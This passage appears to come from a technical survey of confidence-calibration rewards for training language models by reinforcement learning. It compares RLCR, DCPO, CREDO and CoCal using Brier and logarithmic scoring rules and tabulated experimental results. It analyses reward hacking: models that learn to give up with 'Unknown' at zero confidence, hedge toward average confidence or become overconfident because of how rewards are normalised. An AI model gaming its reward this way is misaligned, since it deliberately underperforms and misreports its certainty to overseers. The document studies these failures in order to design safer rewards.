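At k = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was about a sixth lower than with the binary reward on easy questions and more than half lower on hard ones. A trainer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.279 to 0.286, while accuracy on hard questions fell from 0.122 to 0.096. AUROC would not have revealed the problem either, since it was higher at k = 2 (0.89) than under RLCR (0.75). An answer of "Unknown" at zero confidence is very easy to tell from a right one, so a high AUROC means little unless accuracy has held up.

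Across the datasets, the break-even point of 50% fits the results quite well. Doubling the weight did no harm where about two thirds of answers were right under the binary reward, and a lot of harm where about 42% were. Within the datasets the fit is poorer. Accuracy on the hardest third of BigMath was 0.32 under the binary reward and stayed there at k = 2, whereas accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath fell from 0.53 to zero. This may be because a missing passage is easy to notice, while a hard BigMath problem may look much like the others. The model got only 25% of BigMath right when reinforcement learning began, so giving up would have earned a higher reward on many questions at first, yet the model didn't end up doing so. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when this kind of hacking arises.

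The results also depend on the model. Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, did not collapse on DeepMath at k = 2 and reached 0.69. On HotpotQA-Modified it scored 0.437 with the binary reward, 0.417 with RLCR and 0.370 at k = 2. The incentive to give up follows from the formula, so it applies to a model of any size, but we can't tell from these experiments how readily a much larger model would act on it.

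### Making a logarithmic reward safe

The ordinary logarithmic rule can still favor giving up when a bonus for correctness is added, however small the weight on the logarithm. As stated confidence approaches zero, the reward for a right answer falls without limit, so at zero confidence a right answer always earns less than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward therefore falls before it rises as the chance of success increases. With a bonus of 1 and the logarithm at full weight, an honest attempt beats giving up only above a 65% chance of success. Qwen 2.5 trained this way had an accuracy of 0.095 on HotpotQA-Modified and zero on DeepMath.

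The remedy is to keep stated confidence away from zero and reduce the weight of the logarithmic term to match. Tan and colleagues convert the model's stated confidence, an integer from 0 to 100, into a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With the logarithmic term weighted by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the model cannot state a confidence low enough for giving up to increase its reward. Accuracy was then 0.419 on HotpotQA-Modified and 0.433 on DeepMath, about the same as with the binary reward.

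In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive similar rewards from threshold scoring. They aim for behavioral calibration, where a model answers if its chance of being right reaches a threshold set by the user and otherwise declines. They first put the threshold in the prompt and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the matching penalties, but the refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. The model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a guess carries no penalty.

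They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. Spreading the thresholds evenly gives the RLCR formula. Concentrating them near 0 and 1 gives a clipped logarithmic reward. Under this reward, right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest permitted confidence, so it too only just meets the condition. They trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones.

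| Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.291 | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| Binary | 0.361 | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.395 | 0.902 | 0.161 |
| Clipped logarithm | 0.364 | 0.854 | 0.179 |

A three-point difference in accuracy on 100 problems could easily be chance, but there is no sign of giving up. The two calibration rewards are harder to compare, because Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the logarithmic one. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model trained with the Brier term got about 6% right both before and after training. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but its smoothed calibration error was still 0.46, down from 0.82.

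Wu and colleagues also tried estimating whether an answer was correct without using stated confidence. Their training algorithm includes a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the text so far. With a model trained on the binary reward, the critic's prediction at the end of each response had an AUROC of 0.88 on BeyondAIME, almost as good as the best stated confidence. Much of the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was therefore available without a calibration reward or extra checking.

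Another way to prevent giving up is to hold the answer fixed, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their logarithmic reward has no bonus for correctness, so a model could exploit it if the reward also trained the answers. They clip probabilities at 0.001 only to keep the logarithm finite. When they trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, expected calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 0.63. In four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC rose from 0.56–0.68 to 0.86–0.91.

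None of this improvement can come from written checks, because the prompt allows only an answer and a number from 0 to 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute it to information about correctness that the model already holds internally, which makes this a clear case of reading out. The improvement carried over less well to other subjects. The model trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.66 on medical questions and 0.64 on commonsense questions, and its calibration error on the commonsense questions did not improve. Because the answer is held fixed, the model also gets no reward for correcting it.

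### Rules that lean towards too much or too little confidence

Safe rewards can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues compare it with rules that are more lenient towards overconfidence and rules that are harsher. One of the harsher rules is a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows the expected loss for a model with a 60% chance of being right, and how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified.

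| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% | Overconfidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.06 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.05 |

In theory, every rule here except the binary reward makes the true probability the best report. A model that is unsure of its own chances does best by stating its average estimate. Reports lean to one side when the stated number is imprecise or training stops early. If reports scatter around the intended value, the model loses less reward by shifting them towards the side that is penalized less. Models also start out overconfident, and a very lenient rule does little to change that. Under Overconfidence-1000, a model that states 100% when the true chance is 60% loses only 0.016 in expected reward,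 compared with 0.16 under RLCR.

The results support the theory best for the most lenient rules. Both the binary reward and Overconfidence-1000 left Qwen 2.5 clearly more overconfident than RLCR did on HotpotQA-Modified, BigMath and the original HotpotQA. The order of the other rules is less reliable. On HotpotQA-Modified, the harsh hybrid left Qwen 3 slightly more overconfident than RLCR did (0.18 compared with 0.15).

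A small average bias can also hide large errors. After RLCR training, Qwen 2.5 was only 2 points overconfident overall on BigMath, but it was 9 points underconfident on the easiest third of questions and 19 points overconfident on the hardest third. This is partial hedging, because the model's confidence stayed too close to the average.

The choice of rule also affects the confidence levels at which checking raises the reward most, because the gain from a small check is proportional to the curvature of the honest reward. That curvature is 2 everywhere under RLCR and 1/(1 − p) under the hybrid. At 90% confidence, a small check gains five times as much under the hybrid as under RLCR, but at 10% it gains only a little over half as much. The hybrid does not reward giving up, though it gives very little reward for progress on hard questions. An honest model with a 20% chance of success receives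 0.021 under the hybrid, compared with 0.04 under RLCR. This may be why Qwen 2.5 reached an accuracy of only 0.26 on DeepMath with the hybrid, compared with 0.41 under RLCR, although both rewards pass the test.

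## Does the reward shape the reasoning or only the confidence number?

RLCR computes one reward for a whole response, and the training algorithm determines how that reward affects each token. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the response's group to get an advantage, then applies that advantage equally to every token, from the first line of reasoning to the last digit of the confidence. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

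### One score for every token

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. It states 90% confidence on seven of them, of which four are right and three are wrong. On the eighth, its answer is also wrong, but it checks its work, finds a problem and states 20% confidence. The average reward is 0.19.

| Attempts | RLCR reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right, state 90% | 0.99 | +0.80 |
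| 3 wrong, state 90% | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| 1 wrong, checked, states 20% | −0.04 | −0.23 |

The check raised the attempt's reward by 0.77, but its tokens still get a negative advantage. Training therefore makes the check slightly less likely, along with the faulty reasoning before it, though it discourages unchecked errors more.

The advantage a checked attempt gets depends heavily on the other attempts in the group. If all eight had been wrong, seven at 90% confidence and the checked one at 20%, the average reward would be −0.71 and the checked attempt would get an advantage of +0.67. The binary reward gives no training signal in such a group, because every advantage is zero. If all eight had been right, a check that raised the confidence from 90% to 98% would have added only 0.01 to the reward.

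Over many groups, the credit for checking is positive. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and uses the check from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model states 90% confidence unless a check fails, in which case it states 20%. In 100 checked attempts, the check catches 28 of the 40 errors, which raises the reward by 0.77 each time. It also fails 6 right answers, which lowers the reward by 0.63 each time. The net gain is about 0.18 per attempt, although the model could get half of that by always stating 60% and never checking.

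Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group. With eight attempts, the average step is an eighth smaller but has the same direction.

In a single group, though, luck affects the reward far more than checking does. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1.80 more than a wrong one, ten times the average gain from checking, and GRPO applies that difference to the check's tokens too. An empty "let me verify" in a right attempt gets +0.80, while the real check in our example gets −0.23. PPO (proximal policy optimization) can remove some of this noise by comparing the result with a critic's prediction at each token, using a critic like the one Wu and colleagues used.

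### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can stop a proper scoring rule from favoring honest probabilities. They studied forecasts of chance events, where every attempt in a group predicts the same outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The model gives a probability of 70% in half its attempts and 90% in the other half, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

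| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90% | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the honest forecast scores better on average, because overconfidence often brings a small gain but occasionally a large loss. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since the event is more likely than not, the gain happens more often than the loss, and the overconfident forecast scores better on average.

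Bereket and Leskovec found in a simulation that training with the division pushed forecasts to 99% for every event more likely than not and to 1% for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. The model's expected calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, at nearly the same accuracy. Both experiments used the logarithmic rule. For the Brier score, they calculated the advantages without training a model and found the same bias.

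This problem affects RLCR less because attempts at the same question can give different answers. In the group of eight above, the division scales all the advantages by the same factor. But if every attempt gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, as in the forecasting task, and the same bias appears.

The division can also turn a trivial difference in confidence into a large penalty. Suppose all eight attempts are right, seven at 90% confidence and one at 80%. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.96, so the more cautious attempt is 0.026 below the average. After the division, its advantage is −2.65, more than twice the −1.19 that a confident error gets in the mixed group. Training then makes every step of a sound solution less likely because the attempt ended with 80% instead of 90%. Damani and colleagues dropped the division, reasoning that this might help the model learn from cases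 of extreme miscalibration.

### Which tokens should get which reward?

The analysis in an RLCR response comes after the answer and can't change it, but training still rewards or penalizes the analysis tokens according to whether the answer is correct. For those tokens, this binary reward is only noise, so a trainer could withhold it from them without losing anything.

If training withholds the Brier term from the reasoning tokens, a check during the reasoning would earn credit only when it corrects the answer. A check that leaves the answer unchanged would earn nothing, whereas it was worth 0.092 in the earlier example.

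Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with the binary reward and trained it further with the Brier score alone, applied only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy on HotpotQA held at 62.0%, but AUROC (0.53 vs. 0.69) and expected calibration error (0.08 vs. 0.03) were both worse than with RLCR. This may suggest that the reward has to apply to the reasoning too. However, RLCR started from the base model, and Damani and colleagues think the binary-trained model may have been a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs were less varied.

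### DCPO: a separate reward for the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two rewards from the start. In its method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. A mask applies the binary reward only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence reward only to those after it. The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the attempt's own outcome (1 or 0) and the success rate of its group of attempts.

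The success rate in the group of eight is 0.5, so the target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. The advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are as follows.

| Attempts | Advantage of the reasoning | Advantage of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right, state 90% | +0.50 | +0.18 |
| 3 wrong, state 90% | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| 1 wrong, checked, states 20% | −0.50 | +0.28 |

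The stated 20% gets the most credit of any confidence in the group, but the check that led to it gets −0.50, the same as the reasoning in the wrong answers that were not checked. DCPO rewards a check only if it makes the answer right, just as the binary reward does.

The confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule either, because it uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target. At a success rate of 60%, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and a model that cannot tell them apart does best by stating 80%. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence under their method equals the true success rate, but their proof assumes a strictly proper rule.

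DCPO worked well in practice. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 math problems, with eight attempts per problem and at most 3,000 tokens per response. They tested the model on five problem sets, including AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American math competition.

| Training | AIME24 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
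| RLCR | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR on AIME24, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.82. It reached this calibration without giving the model a direct incentive to check its answers. Responses were also no longer than under GRPO, averaging 1,292 tokens compared with 1,300. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to report information it already had about whether its answers were right.

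### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident, meaning its average confidence on a question exceeds its accuracy, and that its right attempts carry more confidence on average than its wrong ones. To raise accuracy, training has to make right attempts more common, which also raises average confidence because those attempts are the more confident ones. But an update that improves calibration has to lower average confidence.

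The proof's weak point is that it holds accuracy fixed when deriving the direction of the calibration update, even though the other update is raising accuracy. In the group of eight, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.31. If right attempts become more common until accuracy reaches 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.83, but the gap shrinks to 0.23. In general, making right attempts more common cannot raise average confidence faster than accuracy, because a right attempt's confidence exceeds a wrong one's by at most 1. Learning to answer better in this way therefore never widens the gap for an overconfident model.

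RLCR also scores each attempt separately, whereas the proof compares averages. At 90% confidence, the Brier term deducts 0.01 from a right answer and 0.81 from a wrong one, which strengthens the incentive to be right. It weakens that incentive only when confidence is below 50%, which is why RLCR rewards effort less on hard questions.

Ma and colleagues' own results fit this account better than they fit a general conflict. RLCR was 1.6 to 3.0 points more accurate than GRPO on the three easier test sets. It was less accurate only on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, by 7.2 and 4.2 points, the two sets where the GRPO model got fewer than half the problems right. Each set has only 30 problems, so 7.2 points is about two problems, and this is weak evidence.

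RLCR's average loss also depends on whether the GRPO model's prompt asks for a confidence. The loss is 0.9 points when the prompt asks for one, as in the figures above, and 3.9 points when it doesn't, because the GRPO model's average rises from 57.4% to 60.4%.

### When the reward barely moves the number

A calibration reward can even fail to change the stated confidence much. GRPO learns only from the confidence values the model states, and most models rarely state low ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5% of the responses they sampled from three models stated a confidence below 50%. They also prove that training pushes the model towards a value in proportion to the probability that the model states it.

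Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other one. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.57 when it states 90% and 0.21 when it states 30%. But because the model rarely states 30%, training pushes it towards that value with a strength of only 0.0036, compared with 0.09 if it stated the two values equally often. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values without learning which answers were more likely to be correct. To address this, they teach the model a wide range of confidences by imitation before reinforcement learning.

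*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme case. With an RLCR-style reward, the average confidence of Qwen3-14B stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, so they show that such a failure can happen but not that it is typical. They still suggest that models may not learn to hedge easily, because training has few chances to reward low confidence if the model almost never states it.

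### CREDO: training the confidence directly

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid this problem by not sampling a number at all. In their method, CREDO (Confidence Readout), the model writes an answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, and then reaches a slot for one of two special tokens, "high" or "low". Its confidence is the relative probability of the first:

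confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This confidence number changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the trainer can calculate how to adjust them to bring the confidence closer to its target, as in ordinary supervised learning, without waiting for the model to sample a better value. The penalty is the squared distance from a target that, as in DCPO, mixes the attempt's outcome with the group's success rate.

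Reinforcement learning still trains the text, giving answer tokens credit for correctness and analysis tokens credit when the confidence that follows is close to its target. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome is far from the stated confidence, so training discourages the reasoning behind an error more when the model was confident than when it was doubtful. The confidence therefore affects how the model learns to reason, but the reasoning still gets no positive credit when a check leaves a wrong answer in place.

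Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method and averaged the results over seven math sets and four programming sets.

| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Code accuracy | Code ECE | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
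| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO's calibration probably doesn't come from recalculating after the answer, because the model is prompted not to solve the problem again or change its answer. In a single run without the analysis, calibration error in math stayed almost the same (0.096 compared with 0.094), while AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90.

Accuracy fell more, from 75.3% to 70.9%, and Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning about confidence improves the model's answers. Since the analysis comes after the answer, it could improve answers only by changing what the model learns in training. But raising the weight of the calibration penalty from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered accuracy about as much, to 70.8%. A difference of this size between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that the analysis improves accuracy.

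Fan and colleagues asked for a confidence from the GRPO model, which had been trained with a binary reward and no calibration reward. Instead of using the digit it wrote, they averaged all the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Its AUROC in math rose from 0.78 to 0.86, higher than RLCR's 0.85 by the same method, though its confidence was still badly inflated, with a calibration error of 0.19. The GRPO model could already rank its answers about as well as the RLCR model, but the digits it wrote reflected only part of this ability.

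### A confidence estimate from outside the model

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration training from reasoning training completely. Its method, CoCal, trains a reasoning model with the binary reward alone. A small second network reads the model's activations and learns to predict whether each response is right, but this calibration signal never reaches the reasoning model's parameters.

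On five math sets with Qwen3-8B, the second network had a calibration error of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR and 0.139 and 0.831 for DCPO. A trainer can therefore keep the calibration reward away from the reasoning without losing calibration, though this removes the extra incentive to check. However, CoCal's estimate is available only to someone with access to the activations, and the model's own stated confidence does not improve.

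### Why the accuracy results disagree

Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR, while later papers report losses of up to 10 points.

| Comparison | Model and task | RLCR accuracy minus binary-reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −0.9 points |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | −0.2 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | −0.9 |
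| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | −0.9 or −3.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | −2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | −2.8 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | −9.9 |

The model does not explain the disagreement, since Damani and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B. Question difficulty may explain part of it. Their models got between 60% and 75% of the test questions right, a range where RLCR strongly rewards improvement. In Fan and colleagues' runs, RLCR lost 6.9 points on AIME 2025 and 4.6 on AIME 2024, but less than 1 point on two much easier sets. Two other results do not fit this explanation. RLCR lost only 1 point on AIME 2026, and with smaller models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for which all these problems are harder, it was slightly more accurate than GRPO in single runs.

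Noise in the training signal is another possible explanation. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per question, while Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues sampled eight. Both later papers also define GRPO with the division by the standard deviation. If their RLCR runs kept that step, small differences in confidence could have led to heavy penalties for sound solutions, as in the example of eight right answers. A mask would prevent this, which may be the real reason DCPO protects accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled. In their experiments, the size of the training updates also fluctuated much more under RLCR than under DCPO. Running RLCR with and without the division on the same math problems would test this explanation directly.

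Differences in implementation also affect accuracy. DCPO should not change accuracy, yet it scored 1.6 points above GRPO in Fan and colleagues' runs and 5.0 points below CoCal in Ni and colleagues'. Both groups used the same base model and drew training problems from the same dataset. Given that spread, RLCR's losses of 2 or 3 points could come from implementation details. The loss of 9.9 points is harder to explain this way, but it comes from one set of experiments.

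*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a form of threshold scoring. With abstention switched off, models of 4 and 30 billion parameters trained with RLEC answered about as accurately as models trained with the binary reward. This is some evidence that rewarding calibration does not have to make answers worse in models of up to 30 billion parameters, though the leading models of late 2026 are much larger.

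## Do trained models tell right answers from wrong ones, or just sound less sure?

A model's Brier score improves if the model lowers its confidence to match its success rate, or if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split it into parts that do.

### Splitting the Brier score

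*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well language models assess their own performance, uses Murphy's formula. If we put answers with the same stated confidence into one group, then

Brier score = squared calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

The squared calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. It is also the Brier score of a model that gives p as its confidence in every answer.

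The table applies the formula to the ten answers from the first section, six of which are right. It adds an overconfident sorter, whose stated confidence is 100% where the sorting model's is 80%, and 80% where the sorting model's is 40%.

| | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
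| Overconfident sorter | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Sorting model | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Hedging, the change from the first row to the second, removes calibration error but adds no resolution. The overconfident sorter and the sorting model rank the answers identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.71, but the overconfident sorter has a worse Brier score than a model that always gives 60% confidence.

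Checking and reading out both raise resolution. When a check leaves the answer unchanged, the gain is the variance of the probability after the check. For a calibrated model, this variance is the resolution that the check adds. The average RLCR reward equals p² plus resolution minus squared calibration error, where p is the model's accuracy.

### How Damani and colleagues tested RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained two models from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the first on HotpotQA-Modified, a version of HotpotQA in which a third of the questions come with both of the passages needed to answer them, a third with only one and a third with neither. They trained the second on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, choosing problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at most 70% of the time.

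They tested the first model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both passages present, and on six unfamiliar datasets covering obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. For comparison, they measured the confidence of a model trained with the binary reward in four ways. They asked it to state its confidence as a number. They trained a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict from the question and the full solution whether the answer was right. They fitted a probe, a much simpler predictor that uses only the model's last layer of activations. Finally, they averaged the probabilities the model had given to the tokens of its answer.

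| | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar AUROC | HotpotQA Brier | Unfamiliar Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Binary reward, classifier trained on Brier score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
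| Binary reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Binary reward, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR's expected calibration error on HotpotQA was less than a tenth of the binary-reward model's, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

### How much would a flat confidence achieve?

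The binary-reward model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and nearly always certain, which gives a Brier score of 0.37. RLCR scored 0.21, an improvement of 0.16. A model with RLCR's accuracy of 62.1% that stated 62.1% confidence on every answer would score 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. It would achieve about 0.135 of the improvement, or between 81% and 87% allowing for rounding in the published figures, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

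The next table repeats the comparison for each dataset, using the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | Binary-reward Brier | Flat-confidence Brier | RLCR Brier | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.247 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.238 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
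| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.243 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.118 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

RLCR scores better than the flat confidence on three of the eight datasets, the same on MATH-500 and worse on the other four. But the flat confidence has an unfair advantage on unfamiliar tasks, because it uses the model's accuracy on each dataset, which isn't available to the model. Using the average accuracy on the six unfamiliar datasets, 56%, as the confidence for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.246, which is clearly worse than RLCR's average of 0.21.

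The model also learned more than a single confidence level to give for every question. Its accuracy on questions like those it trained on was about 44%. If it had stated 44% confidence on every ordinary HotpotQA question, its expected calibration error there would have been about 0.18 and its Brier score 0.27. Its actual calibration error was 0.03, which means that its confidence rose when the passages it needed were present.

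On unfamiliar datasets, however, the RLCR model's confidence varied much less than its accuracy. If the calibration errors within each dataset all lie in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. This partial hedging gave it a higher expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA (0.30) than the binary-reward model (0.09), which was usually almost certain and so was better calibrated on an easy dataset. RLCR still separated right answers from wrong ones better there, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50.

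Expected calibration error can mislead in another way. Ma and colleagues point out that it can fall during training simply because accuracy rises. In Damani and colleagues' math experiment, the binary reward, which does not reward calibration, lowered calibration error from 0.39 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 56% to 73%.

The earlier calculations predicted that a model would first learn its average accuracy and only later, if at all, learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) offers some support from supervised training, in which a model learns confidence from labelled examples. With few labels, its calibration-only method had a low calibration error but a weak AUROC, because confidence stayed close to average accuracy.

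### Where RLCR sorts better, and where it doesn't

The rise in AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69 overstates what the model learned about its own errors. The binary-reward model scored 0.50 because it stated almost the same confidence every time. Its answer-token probabilities were far too high to use directly as confidence estimates, but they ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.72. That is as good as RLCR's 0.69, since both figures have an error margin of about 0.04. On HotpotQA, RLCR may therefore have taught the model to state a distinction already present in its token probabilities after ordinary training.

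The results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence for RLCR. Its AUROC averages 0.68 on these tasks, while no alternative averages more than 0.60. AUROC was calculated separately for each dataset and then averaged, so a model can't raise its score just by being less confident on harder datasets. Most of RLCR's lead comes from TriviaQA (0.73 compared with 0.57 for the best alternative) and CommonsenseQA (0.73 compared with 0.65). On the two math datasets, the binary-reward model's answer probabilities scored higher than RLCR (0.79 and 0.78 compared with 0.72 and 0.74).

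Two other models gained much less on HotpotQA itself. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR cut expected calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 but raised AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58. Its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than the model could get by giving every answer the same confidence. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.236 possible with a constant confidence. Both models gained more on unfamiliar tasks, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo-2 and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen3.

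In the math experiment, plain RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the separate classifier did, with an average AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78 on three math sets. Its written analyses were often generic, so Damani and colleagues added a warm-up before RLCR. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, verify 500 of the base model's solutions step by step, then trained the base model to imitate those verifications. With the warm-up, RLCR's AUROC matched the classifier's 0.78. The table shows how far each method's Brier score fell below the score from giving every answer the same confidence, at the same accuracy.

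| Test set | RLCR | Warm-up, then RLCR | Binary reward, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| MATH-500 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.021 |
| GSM8K | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Rounding can shift each figure by about 0.005, so the GSM8K row shows little, but on the other two sets the warm-up clearly helps.

In one of the paper's examples, five friends watch 91 films between them, counting repeats, and the task is to work out how many different films they saw. The correct answer is 63. The plain RLCR model answered 71 with 60% confidence, and its analysis discussed a possible ambiguity in the wording. The model with the warm-up answered 76 with 30% confidence, and its analysis identified an error in its solution, which had added shared films back in. The second analysis is much closer to checking the answer, although a single chosen example can't show how common this is.

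If the improvement does come from checking, much of it is due to imitating a stronger model, because the calibration reward alone had not produced it. The warm-up lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, partly because the model put stray numbers in its answers to non-mathematical questions. An extra line in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered AUROC on those tasks from 0.66 to 0.62.

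### Results from other groups

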